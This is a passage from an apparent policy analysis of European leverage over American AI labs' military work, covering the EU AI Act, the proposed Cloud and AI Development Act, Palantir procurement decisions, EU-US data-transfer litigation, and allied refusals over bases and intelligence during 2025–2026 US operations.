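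The EU meets the conditions on size, capacity and consumers. But it has no strict rule on defense work, and separate contracts and networks already divide the product, so a lab can follow European rules in Paris and American ones at Central Command.

The underlying model is harder to split, because a lab trains it once at great cost and then adapts it for different customers. European rules on how a lab trains and tests that model could therefore affect the military version too. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, or face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Pentagon may end up with a model that a lab tested partly to satisfy Brussels. This Brussels effect concerns how safely the lab builds the model and leaves the military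 free to choose how to use it.

### The AI Act's military exclusion

EU lawmakers deliberately left military use out of the AI Act. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of organization sells or uses them. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and according to the act's preamble, international law is better suited to regulating military AI. The exclusion also applies to European armies, so governments that dislike the Pentagon's use of AI have their own reason to keep the exclusion.

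Because of the word "exclusively," the act can still cover some uses of a system that a lab sells to an army. If a French police force uses the same system, the act applies to the police use but not to the army's.

### Fines and countermeasures

European fines on American technology companies are larger than the Pentagon's payments to any one lab. Propp (2026), in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, lists fines of €500 million against Apple and €200 million against Meta under the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest online platforms. The EU also fined X, the social network in the same corporate group as xAI, €120 million under the Digital Services Act, which covers online content. But each fine punishes a specific offense in the European market, and supplying the US military is not an offense under either law. If the Commission used a content case to punish X for Grok's military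 work, the EU's courts could annul the decision as a misuse of powers.

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, gives the EU much wider options, including tariffs, limits on services and investment, and exclusion from public contracts. The EU can use it only in response to economic coercion, which means that a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to force a policy choice on the EU or a member state. A lab's contract with its own country's military does not coerce anyone in Europe. The instrument could apply if Washington later threatened tariffs to make the EU withdraw a rule on the labs.

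The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument is slow to use. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, after which the member states vote by qualified majority, and the EU holds talks with the other government before taking any countermeasure. The EU had never used the instrument when Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland in January 2026, and it did not use it then, although France's president called for it. A lab would reasonably think that a threat requiring this procedure is unlikely to be carried out.

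### CADA and public buyers

A government can stop buying a product without having to show an offense or coercion. The European Commission wants to coordinate such choices through the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which it proposed on June 3, 2026. Propp writes that Microsoft, Amazon and Google control more than 70 percent of the European cloud market, and European providers about 15 percent. The Commission fears that American authorities could use the CLOUD Act, a data-access law, to obtain European files, or that American sanctions could force a provider to cut off service. Under the proposal, public bodies would assign each sensitive contract one of four assurance levels, each adding requirements to the one below.

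| Level | What the provider must show | Commission's estimate of public contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An EU entity, which may be an American company's subsidiary, hosts the data in the EU, and no foreign law makes the provider report unexploited software flaws to a foreign government | About 70 percent |
| 2 | Foreign governments can neither reach the data nor switch off the service | About 20 percent |
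| 3 | No foreign country or foreign company controls the provider | Under 10 percent |
| 4 | No foreign country controls the components either, and the service has the highest EU cybersecurity certification | About 1 percent, mainly defense |

Only levels 3 and 4, which together cover roughly a tenth of contracts, exclude American ownership outright. OVHcloud, a French provider, has estimated that European firms need 15 percent of public procurement closed to foreign competitors to reach a competitive size. American companies may also struggle at level 2, since the CLOUD Act and sanctions law apply to them wherever they store the data. Even level 1 may conflict with American rules on reporting software flaws.

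Article 30, one of two exceptions to the scheme, lets a public body accept a provider below the required level when it has no adequate or reasonable alternative. Propp expects that this could let public bodies keep using the large American companies, because French authorities concluded in 2023 that only Microsoft could run the country's national health data platform. France has since decided to move the platform to a French provider.

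Article 18 lets providers from an "associated" foreign country qualify at level 3. The country must have a Commission decision that it protects personal data adequately, must not require providers to hand over protected non-personal data, and must not force them to cut or degrade service. The United States has the personal data decision for commercial transfers, but its sanctions powers could disqualify it under the last condition.

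CADA is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, must both approve it. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* predicts that the large cloud companies will lobby over how the law defines the levels. It identifies the exception for foreign providers at level 3 as the part to watch.

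CADA may well cost American labs money, but it gives them no reason to change their military contracts. A lab that gave up all its Pentagon work would still fail level 3 because it would still be American, and one that doubled its Pentagon work could still sell at level 1 through a European subsidiary. Amending CADA's percentages would not change this.

A European ministry could instead offer to buy from any lab that promised foreigners the protection from surveillance that OpenAI promises Americans. But EU procurement law requires a buyer's conditions to relate to the contract, not to a bidder's general corporate policy. A Spanish ministry could demand safeguards for the records it gives a lab, but probably not for records from elsewhere that the lab handles in Virginia. Defense ministries have more freedom, since the EU treaties let a state depart from the usual rules to protect its essential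 security interests.

### What European militaries asked of Palantir

European defense ministries have recently rejected Palantir's software, which lets armies combine data and pick out targets. Their decisions differ in detail, but their reasons are similar.

Germany has gone furthest. In April 2026 its armed forces ruled Palantir out of a military cloud and AI project (Großwald, *Bundeswehr Will Not Use Palantir for Military Cloud and AI Project*, 2026). Thomas Daum, who leads Germany's cyber defense, said he was interested in what the software could do but called it "simply inconceivable" to let industry staff into the national database (Euronews, 2026). In May, *Europe's answer to Palantir?* (Koschyk and Joslyn, 2026) reported that the domestic intelligence service was also turning Palantir down, and described German concerns about transparency and reliance on an American vendor. Some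 German police forces still use a limited version.

By November the German armed forces had a shortlist without Palantir on it. InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters investigation, cites a source who said that none of the candidates equals Palantir's software. But they could cover about 80 percent of the army's needs within a year and would keep the data under German control. Germany is accepting a somewhat worse tool in return for independence. A foreign buyer must be willing to make that trade before a supplier will take its threats seriously.

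Swiss army staff had reached a similar view earlier. The magazine Republik reported in December 2025 that an internal army assessment had advised against Palantir because staff could not rule out American access to the data.

France moved to cut its ties with Palantir in June 2026, according to Ynetnews' *France moves to cut Palantir ties in tech sovereignty push*, which reported that American limits on foreign access to advanced models had increased European worries. The French defense procurement agency is developing a battlefield system called Arcadia and wants a version that troops can use by mid-2027. German officials fear that Arcadia would only replace an American supplier with a French one, leaving them still dependent, according to internal notes described in The Next Web's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*. European governments would need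 to trust one another's suppliers more than this to jointly threaten to restrict market access.

The Dutch armed forces already use some Palantir products and plan to switch to European software within two years. The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (2026), however, described the defense minister's promise as a switch where possible.

In Britain, disputes over Palantir have mainly concerned its civilian contracts. Members of Parliament asked the National Health Service to reconsider a £330 million contract with the company, and London's mayor blocked its deal with the Metropolitan Police over privacy and cost. Meanwhile, the Ministry of Defence announced a strategic partnership with Palantir in September 2025.

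NATO bought Palantir's system in 2025 after a procurement of about six months. Pierre Vandier, the French admiral in charge of modernizing the alliance's forces, defended the choice in May 2026, saying Palantir had "no real competitor" that could deliver as quickly, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says*. Planners who want the system American forces already use are unlikely to ask Palantir to stop supplying those forces.

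None of these governments is reported to have asked Palantir to change its work for the US military. They wanted control of their own data and a supplier that Washington could not switch off, and they could get both by buying elsewhere. Oren (2026) reported on December 1, in *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*, that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, called European officials reckless for turning away from American technology. His reaction suggests that the losses annoy him, but no one has given him terms for winning the customers back.

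A ministry also loses its leverage over Palantir when it leaves, because it has no more orders to withhold. While it still depends on Palantir, it cannot credibly threaten to leave. It could bargain best when it has a workable alternative but has not yet switched. The Netherlands may be in that position for the next two years, but its stated aim is to replace the software.

### How Washington answers European rules

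A government that uses its market as leverage must expect Washington to respond. Propp noted in June 2026 that the second Trump administration had not yet used trade measures to retaliate on behalf of American technology companies. Its ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, had repeatedly attacked the two digital laws, and the US Trade Representative, the office that runs American trade policy, had listed the fines in its annual report without acting on them. The advocates' best evidence is that the EU fined three large American companies and no tariffs followed.

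Washington has used other kinds of pressure, however, and some of it has worked. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on digital services that would have fallen mainly on American companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, before collecting the first payments. In December 2025, shortly after the fine on X, the Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named several, including SAP and Spotify. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from the United States. The EU, which is larger than Canada and can hold out longer, kept its laws.

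The EU has been less firm when its whole trade with America was at stake. In July 2025 it accepted a 15 percent American tariff on most of its exports to the US and held back the countermeasures it had prepared. A lab judging whether the EU would close its market over Pentagon contracts would have to consider that settlement. It would also have reason to expect the US to respond more harshly than it did to the platform fines, because the dispute would concern weapons and intelligence.

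The companies' response to CADA is another warning for the advocates. Propp writes that American cloud providers took their concerns privately to the Commerce Department, which has begun talking to European officials about it. A lab that faced a European ban over its military work could do the same. The EU would then be bargaining with the American government, which wants that work to continue, and the lab would have a stronger reason to stay on good terms with the Pentagon.

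## Data-protection law and American security practice

A European threat to shut out American labs would soon become a negotiation with Washington, and the EU gave ground in its biggest trade negotiation with Trump. It has done better over personal data. Since 2013, two presidents have limited what American agencies may do with foreigners' communications, and the second, Joe Biden, also created a tribunal for Europeans' complaints. Biden acted because the EU's highest court had twice struck down the arrangement that let American companies transfer Europeans' data to the United States. People who think foreign leverage comes from law rather than trade rely on this record, since no other foreign law has so clearly changed American security rules.

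### How a privacy law reaches American intelligence

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force in the EU since May 2018, covers companies anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU. A company may send personal data abroad freely only if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects it adequately. According to Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge*, this means the country's level of protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Without such a decision, a company needs another legal tool, usually standard contractual clauses, which are terms that the Commission drafts and the recipient abroad signs. A company that breaks the transfer rules risks a fine of up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover.

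The GDPR does not govern the national security work of EU member states, because the EU treaties leave that to each government. But it does apply when an American company's Irish subsidiary sends a customer's records to California, because a private firm is moving the data for commercial reasons. Before the European Commission can find that a country protects data adequately, Article 45 requires it to examine that country's laws on defense and national security and its authorities' access to data. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, confirmed in 2020 that the GDPR covers a commercial transfer even if a foreign intelligence agency may read the data on arrival.

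American officials have long called this a double standard, since the EU holds Washington to conditions that it cannot impose on Paris or Berlin. The complaint has some force, though judges also review what European agencies do. In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, ruled against British bulk interception, partly because no independent body had authorized it in advance. Britain lost no data traffic over the ruling, and about a month later the Commission declared British data protection adequate.

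### From Safe Harbor to the Data Protection Review Court

Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was obtaining users' data from Facebook and other American companies. That month Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, asked Ireland's data protection commissioner to stop Facebook's Irish subsidiary from sending his data to the United States. The commissioner refused to investigate. In 2000 the European Commission had accepted that American companies protected data adequately if they promised to follow certain privacy principles, an arrangement called Safe Harbor. Schrems sued, and the Irish High Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

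Before that court ruled, President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28 in January 2014. He told the agencies to respect people's privacy whatever their nationality, limited the use of data collected in bulk to six purposes, such as counterterrorism, and set retention limits for foreigners' data comparable to those for Americans' data. Obama was responding to the uproar over the disclosures, including the news that the NSA had monitored Angela Merkel's phone, and to American technology companies that were losing business abroad, and Schrems's complaint had little influence on his decision.

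On October 6, 2015, the Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor, which more than 4,000 companies had relied on. It held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications violates the essence of the right to privacy, and it objected that Europeans had no legal way to see, correct or delete the data American agencies held on them. The United States offered an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints, and Congress gave citizens of some allied countries limited rights to sue over their records. In July 2016 the Commission approved a replacement called Privacy Shield, relying partly on Obama's directive.

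Schrems revised his complaint, and on July 16, 2020 the court struck down Privacy Shield too. The judges' main concern was Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government compel American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A special American court approves the program each year but not the individual targets. The European judges found that the power had no clear limits, that Obama's directive gave foreigners no rights they could enforce in court, and that the ombudsperson could not give orders to the agencies. They left standard contractual clauses in place but required companies and regulators to stop transfers wherever foreign law made the clauses ineffective. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) summarizes both rulings as finding that American surveillance practice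 failed EU standards for privacy and redress.

Meta told investors in 2022 that without a new arrangement it would probably have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe. Biden signed Executive Order 14086 that October 7. Under the order, agencies may intercept communications only where that is "necessary" and "proportionate" to an intelligence priority, terms central to the European court's reasoning. They may not do so to suppress dissent or to give American companies a commercial advantage. They may still collect in bulk, for a short list of purposes, when targeted collection would not work.

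The order also lets Europeans complain through their national data protection authority. An official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, investigates first. The complainant can then appeal to the Data Protection Review Court, a panel of judges from outside the government whose decisions bind the agencies. Complainants don't have to prove that anyone spied on them, as they would in an ordinary American court, but they never learn whether anyone did. On July 10, 2023, the Commission declared American protection adequate for companies that join the new EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Two months earlier, Ireland had fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend its data transfers to the United States, but the Commission's decision came before Meta had to stop them.

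### Why Washington gave way

The Court of Justice had to decide whether the transfers broke EU law. Unlike a trade minister, it did not have to consider American tariffs, and Washington's displeasure was no reason to drop the case, so p in the inequality was high. Washington's penalty, W, did not apply because no company had to defy Washington. The companies wanted the American government to make the concessions.

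Enforcement was weaker than the judgments. After 2020 most companies switched to standard contractual clauses and kept sending data, and Ireland took almost three years to act against Meta. The Commission also wanted the data to keep flowing, and after each judgment it negotiated a replacement deal that Schrems thought too weak. A complainant could get a transfer deal struck down, but the Commission decided what Washington had to concede for the next one.

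### The Latombe case and the American watchdogs

The current framework is also being challenged in court. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who sits on the board of France's data protection authority, sued in his personal capacity to annul it, as Allioui recounts in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* (2025). The General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed his case on September 3, 2025. It assessed the Commission's decision on the law and facts as of July 2023, so it did not consider later changes in Washington. Even so, Nash (2025) judged in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe* that the ruling left the framework politically fragile.

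Latombe appealed on October 31, 2025, on four grounds listed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025). He argues that the rules for appointing and dismissing the Review Court's judges do not make them independent, and that an executive order is not a law that can establish a tribunal. He also objects that American agencies need no independent authorization before collecting data in bulk, and that the president may secretly update the purposes of bulk collection. The United States is a party to the appeal. Microsoft has permission to join on the Commission's side, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026), so a major Pentagon supplier is defending the framework that contains the American concessions.

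Changes in Washington since 2023 have helped Latombe's argument, whether or not the judges are allowed to consider them. The American Security Project notes that when the Commission approved the framework, it cited supervision by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent American agency. Trump fired the board's Democratic members in January 2025, which left it "impotent as an oversight body", according to a Lawfare article. The board has one member, Beth Williams, and needs three for a quorum.

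The board is still working. In April 2026 its staff issued a report favorable to Section 702 under a special policy for operating without a quorum, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The board was also reviewing the treatment of Europeans' complaints that month, according to Newman's *Handling of EU data-transfer complaints under review by US oversight board* (2026). In July Williams met the responsible EU commissioner, Michael McGrath, to discuss the board's role under Biden's order, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*. But because the president dismissed her former colleagues, a European judge could reasonably doubt that she is free to criticize his agencies.

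On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, counted 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision on the framework and called on the European Commission to withdraw the decision (*US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, 2026). On July 31, the joint board of EU data protection authorities asked the European Commission to examine whether the ruling affected the framework's validity, according to Hunton's *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2026).

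Louisa Klingvall, a senior Commission official, answered in November that the ruling chiefly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data, as Duball reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026). She is right about the FTC, which does not supervise intelligence agencies. But her distinction does not address noyb's other point, that the Review Court is part of the Justice Department and owes its independence to an executive order that Trump can change at any time. Schrems was drafting a new case, and the Latombe ruling was still pending.

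Trump has nevertheless left the order in force. He could revoke it on his own, but the more than 3,700 organizations in the framework would then have to find another legal basis for their transfers. That is probably a large part of why he has kept it, and if so, the European threat still influences an administration with little sympathy for European rules.

### More procedure, and no less collection

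Critics of the concessions object that Washington rewrote its procedures and gave foreigners a way to complain but kept collecting their communications. Published figures support them. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that American agencies targeted 349,823 foreigners under Section 702 in 2025, up 20 percent from 291,824 in 2024. The estimate for 2013, when Schrems filed his complaint, was about 89,000. In 2024 Congress also widened the definition of foreign intelligence to cover international drug trafficking, and the surveillance court approved collection for that purpose in April 2025.

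ODNI attributes such changes to operational priorities, world events and technology, and nobody can tell how many targets there would have been without Biden's order. The number of targets also doesn't measure how agencies treat the data they collect, which many of the order's limits govern. In 2020 the European judges demanded clear limits and a remedy, but they never capped the number of people under surveillance. The United States met much of that demand on paper. The two victories have brought Europeans little visible reduction in surveillance, but they did lead to a tribunal for enforcing the rules, which works in secret.

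European law played no visible part in the expiry of Section 702 in June 2026. Democrats had opposed an extension after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist and former mortgage official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* (2026). Existing court orders let the agencies continue surveillance under the law until March 17, 2027. The reform that privacy advocates in Congress want most is a warrant requirement, as Sledge reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026), and its purpose is to protect Americans.

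### The CLOUD Act

American prosecutors have a separate way to reach data in Europe. Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Dublin, and a federal appeals court agreed with the company in 2016. Congress responded in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it.

Article 48 of the GDPR recognizes a foreign order to hand over data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty, unless the GDPR gives the company another ground for the transfer. A company that receives an American warrant for a European customer's files may therefore have to break one law to obey the other. Britain and Australia have eased the problem by signing agreements with Washington under the CLOUD Act, and the EU opened talks on one in 2019. Providers elsewhere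 depend on an American judge's willingness to take foreign law into account. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval, though he said this had not yet happened.

The CLOUD Act matters less for military AI than European debates about it suggest. It serves criminal investigations and requires a warrant or other legal process, so it gives the Pentagon no general power to gather intelligence. European data law has also had less effect on the Act than on US surveillance. The US issued an executive order limiting surveillance after the EU's top court twice struck down transatlantic data-transfer arrangements, but Article 48 of the GDPR, which restricts transfers of data to foreign authorities, has not led Congress to narrow the reach of US warrants.

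### Three steps from a chat to a target

Suppose Ana, a teacher in Madrid, uses ChatGPT. Her contract is with OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which sends her chats to the United States. If OpenAI volunteered them to an American agency, the GDPR would apply in full. The company would need a legal basis for the disclosure, would have to tell her about it, and would probably violate the rule against using data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. Ireland's regulator could fine OpenAI and order it to stop.

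The result changes if the agency compels OpenAI to hand over the chats under Section 702. The Commission has accepted that such access is compatible with adequate protection if it stays within the limits of Biden's order. Ana could complain through the Spanish authority. If the Review Court ruled for her, the agency would have to correct its conduct. OpenAI would be unlikely to face a penalty for obeying, and its contract with the Pentagon would not change.

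Suppose that OpenAI trains a model on Ana's chats and later sells it to the Pentagon. The GDPR covers the training, and regulators have intervened at this stage. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), Ireland's regulator persuaded Meta in June 2024 to delay training on Europeans' public posts by almost a year. In August 2024 the regulator took X to the Irish High Court over the use of such posts to train Grok, and X agreed to suspend the practice permanently. Grok is now on the Pentagon's office portal, so a European regulator has already affected the training of a model that the US military uses. But the regulator objected to the use of people's posts, and would have done the same if Grok had no military customers.

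The sale to the Pentagon is much harder to challenge. The EU's data protection authorities said in a December 2024 opinion that the GDPR does not apply to the later use of a model that was trained unlawfully but then made truly anonymous. If personal data remains in the model, a regulator may in serious cases order the company to delete the model. That would be a far heavier threat than a fine, since the civilian and military versions may share the same underlying model. A lab could reduce this risk and keep its military customer by leaving European users' data out of training, though this would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

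Finally, suppose that Central Command uses the model to pick a target in Iran. The GDPR gives the person targeted no claim, because both he and the operation are outside the EU. Ana has no claim either, because nobody could trace the choice of target to her chats. If a European army chose the target, neither of them would have a claim, because of the exemption for national security.

Where a lab processes data could matter, because the GDPR covers processing by a company's European establishment even when the people concerned live elsewhere. This rule became relevant when Microsoft stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls for Israel's Unit 8200 in European data centers. If a lab processed targeting data in Dublin, Ireland's regulator would therefore have grounds to investigate. But the Pentagon's classified work runs on American military networks, and a lab could avoid the problem by keeping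 it there.

European negotiators could get further with a demand about Ana's communications than with one about targeting. The Commission could ask Washington to add rules on AI analysis to Biden's order, such as a limit on using models to assemble profiles of Europeans from intercepted messages. Because such a rule would bind the agencies, the Pentagon could not escape it by changing suppliers. It would also protect people whom OpenAI's promise about "U.S. persons" leaves out. But, as Latombe and noyb complain, a president can repeal such a rule as easily as he made it.

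### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy on March 30, 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT. OpenAI then cut off Italian users. On April 11 the Garante agreed to lift the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions, and the service returned at the end of the month. Within weeks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, OpenAI had introduced a privacy notice, age checks and a way to opt out of training.

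OpenAI had good reason to agree to the Garante's demands. The regulator had already carried out its threat, the changes cost little, and regulators in other countries were opening their own investigations. Washington did not object to a privacy notice, so OpenAI risked almost no retaliation from the US government by complying. The Garante would have no legal basis for demanding that OpenAI end its work for the Pentagon, and complying with such a demand would cost the company far more and bring Washington into the dispute.

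On November 2, 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found, among other things, that the company had trained its models without establishing a legal basis for using personal data. A Rome judge annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026. Ireland's regulator had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, while the Italian proceedings were still open, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante should then have handed the case over. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. No other European authority had by then issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

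Any long campaign against a lab with its European base in Dublin therefore depends mainly on Ireland's regulator. The judge noted one exception, Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets any national authority take provisional measures when it must act urgently to protect people's rights. These measures last three months at most, but in 2023 OpenAI met Italy's main conditions in about four weeks.

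## Alliance agreements, bases and shared intelligence

Allied defense ministries deal with the American military every day, unlike Ireland's regulator, which can order OpenAI to change how it handles a Spanish user's chats. Some people argue that these ministries have more leverage than regulators or customers, because American forces need things that only allies can supply. American bombers bound for the Middle East cross European airspace and refuel at European bases. Britain's intelligence posts in its Caribbean territories have helped American patrols find smugglers. A Dutch warehouse handles spare parts for hundreds of F-35 fighter jets.

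An ally also bargains with the Pentagon, which writes the terms of the labs' contracts. If the ally won a change to those terms, no lab would have to defy Washington, and the penalty W would drop out of the inequality. An ally's threat to withhold help is easy to believe when its own law forbids that help. A minister bound by such a law is in a similar position to the Court of Justice, which could not trade away its rulings on data transfers.

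### What the agreements let a partner refuse

Base agreements generally leave the host country sovereign over the site and define what visiting forces may do there. Under a 1988 agreement, American forces may use the naval base at Rota and the air base at Morón, both in southern Spain, for bilateral or NATO purposes. Any other use needs the Spanish government's prior consent. Britain and the United States agreed in the early 1950s that they would decide jointly on any emergency use of American bases in Britain. So a host can refuse a mission, but it has no comparable right over how the Americans plan it, including whether they use software in Florida or Virginia to suggest targets.

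Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence as the Five Eyes, a partnership that grew out of a 1946 British-American agreement. An agency that supplies a report can attach conditions, called caveats, on who may see it and how they may use it. It can also stop supplying reports. Caveats reach further than a host government's rights over a base because they still apply after the information has left the country, though the supplier has to trust the recipient to respect them.

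NATO decides by consensus, so any member can block an alliance operation, but not one the United States conducts outside NATO. The United States went to war with Iran in 2026 outside the alliance, so no ally had a vote.

AUKUS, the 2021 pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, is meant to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. Under the pact, the three countries also develop military technology together, including AI that processes the data their patrol aircraft collect on submarines. In 2024 the United States dropped its licensing requirement for much of the defense trade between approved companies in the three countries, but excluded a list of technologies from the exemption. Britain or Australia can stay out of a joint project or withhold its own data, but neither has a vote on what the Pentagon buys for itself.

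### Bases in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on the weekend of February 28, 2026. Spain's foreign minister, José Manuel Albares, ruled out using Spanish bases for anything outside the agreement with Washington or contrary to the UN Charter, according to Militarnyi's *Spain Refuses to Provide USA with Air Bases for Strikes on Iran* (2026). By that Monday, 15 American aircraft had left Rota and Morón. At least seven had landed at Ramstein, the large American air base in Germany, according to Reuters' *Spain refuses to let US use bases for Iran attacks* (2026).

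Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez told parliament that Spain had rejected every flight plan connected with what he called an "illegal war", including those for refueling (The Aviationist, 2026). On March 30 the government said it had closed Spanish airspace to planes taking part in the war. El País reported that Spain's refusal had "complicated" American operations by forcing bombers onto new routes, according to Daily Sabah's *Spain firms anti-war stance, closes airspace to US jets hitting Iran* (2026).

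Trump threatened to cut trade with Spain. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Washington had also made trade threats in 2025, when Sánchez kept his defense spending plan at 2.1 percent of GDP although the rest of NATO had agreed on 5 percent. A host country that refuses can therefore expect a penalty outside the base agreement.

Britain first refused to let the United States use Diego Garcia, a base in the Indian Ocean, while taking care not to criticize Washington, according to an analyst quoted in *Wary of wider conflict, European allies stress they didn’t join Iran strikes* (2026) from RUSI, a British defense think tank. It partly gave way on March 1, when Prime Minister Keir Starmer authorized the use of British bases for "collective self-defence", the right in the UN Charter to help defend a country under attack. American bombers could then fly from Diego Garcia and from RAF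 Fairford in England against Iranian missile launchers, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, citing The Wall Street Journal. Christoph Bergs, an airpower researcher, expected the limit to keep the number of flights from Britain modest (RUSI's *UK confirms US military now using British bases for operations against Iran* (2026)).

Italy turned away American bombers on procedural grounds, sources said at the end of March. The bombers were due to land at Sigonella, in Sicily, on their way to the Middle East, but the Americans had not asked for clearance or consulted Italian commanders, which the treaties on the bases require, according to L'Orient Today. France restricted flights carrying weapons through its airspace and said its tanker planes at Istres would support only its allies in the Gulf, United24 Media reported.

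The Wall Street Journal found, according to Hvylya's summary, that political dissent in Europe had largely failed to constrain the operation, except in Spain. Even there, it mostly moved the work elsewhere. The Americans found other bases for their aircraft only because Germany kept Ramstein open, so a joint refusal would have constrained the flights more. But the allies disagreed about the war, and a government that wants all of them to refuse together has to persuade each one.

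No public account suggests that any of these refusals changed how the Americans used AI. Central Command had reportedly used Claude to identify targets, and that work did not depend on where the planes took off. The British limit comes closest to having an effect, because under Starmer's terms a bomber from Fairford could not legally have struck a target proposed by software unless it was a missile launcher. But commanders could assign other targets to planes flying from elsewhere.

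German courts may eventually require their government to scrutinize American use of bases in Germany more closely. In July 2025 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dismissed a case brought by Yemenis who had lost relatives in an American drone strike in 2012 and objected to the relay of drone signals through Ramstein. The judges accepted that Germany can owe protection to foreigners abroad if its territory is closely enough involved and there is a serious danger of systematic violations of international law, but they found no such danger in that case. A plaintiff who could show that a targeting system routinely confused civilians with fighters might have a better chance, although the defendant would be the German government and most of the evidence would be secret.

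### Withheld intelligence on the drug boats

Britain had refused more quietly some months earlier. For years it had helped the US locate boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean, and the US Coast Guard would stop them and detain the crews. In September 2025 the US military began destroying such boats instead. Sources told CNN that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on the boats more than a month before November 11 (Bertrand, 2025, *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*). Officials in London feared that the US would use British information to select targets, and they considered the strikes, which had killed 76 people, illegal.

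The legal ground is Article 16 of the rules on state responsibility drafted by the UN's International Law Commission. A state that helps another commit a wrongful act is itself responsible if it knows the circumstances and is bound by the same obligation. Sharing intelligence about a boat's position can count as help. *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support*, written by lawyers for Just Security, argued that after 20 announced strikes no government could claim ignorance, and that diplomatic assurances from Washington would probably not reduce the risk enough. It left open whether the governments had acted on legal advice or out of political caution.

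Other partners also limited intelligence sharing. Canada kept working with the Coast Guard but told the Americans not to use its intelligence for the strikes. Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, ordered his law enforcement agencies to stop intelligence dealings with American security agencies for as long as the strikes lasted. The head of Dutch military intelligence said that "sometimes we don't share things anymore". Two Democratic members of Congress, Himes and Castro (2025), quoted the remark in a letter to the director of national intelligence. The Dutch limits also covered some intelligence on Russia, and the Dutch intelligence chiefs linked them to wider worries about politicized intelligence and human rights.

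American officials made no public concessions. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report about Britain "false" without explaining why, and said Europeans should perhaps be thanking the United States. The British government would not comment on intelligence matters and stressed that the United States was its closest ally, according to the Washington Examiner's *UK stops sharing some intel with US over drug vessel strikes* (2025). The strikes continued, and Just Security soon afterward put the death toll at 83.

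In older cases, Germany and other European states froze some intelligence sharing after revelations of torture and secret detention in the years following the attacks of September 11, 2001, and France cut back over the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In all these cases the partner's aim was to stay out of something it thought unlawful. None of them is known to have concerned AI, and a government that withholds intelligence to avoid complicity can achieve that aim even if the operation continues.

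### The Dutch F-35 parts

The longest test of whether an ally can control how its contribution is used is the American-led F-35 fighter jet program, which the Netherlands joined at the start of the century. In 2019 the Pentagon chose a Dutch site as the European warehouse for the parts of more than five hundred jets, according to Just Security. Israel also draws on the warehouse, and a permanent Dutch license from 2016 covered the deliveries to Israel.

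After Israel's response in Gaza to the Hamas attack of October 2023, Oxfam Novib and two other organizations sued the Dutch state. They lost at first, but on February 12, 2024 an appeals court ordered the state to stop all export and transit of F-35 parts with Israel as their final destination. The minister changed the license to comply.

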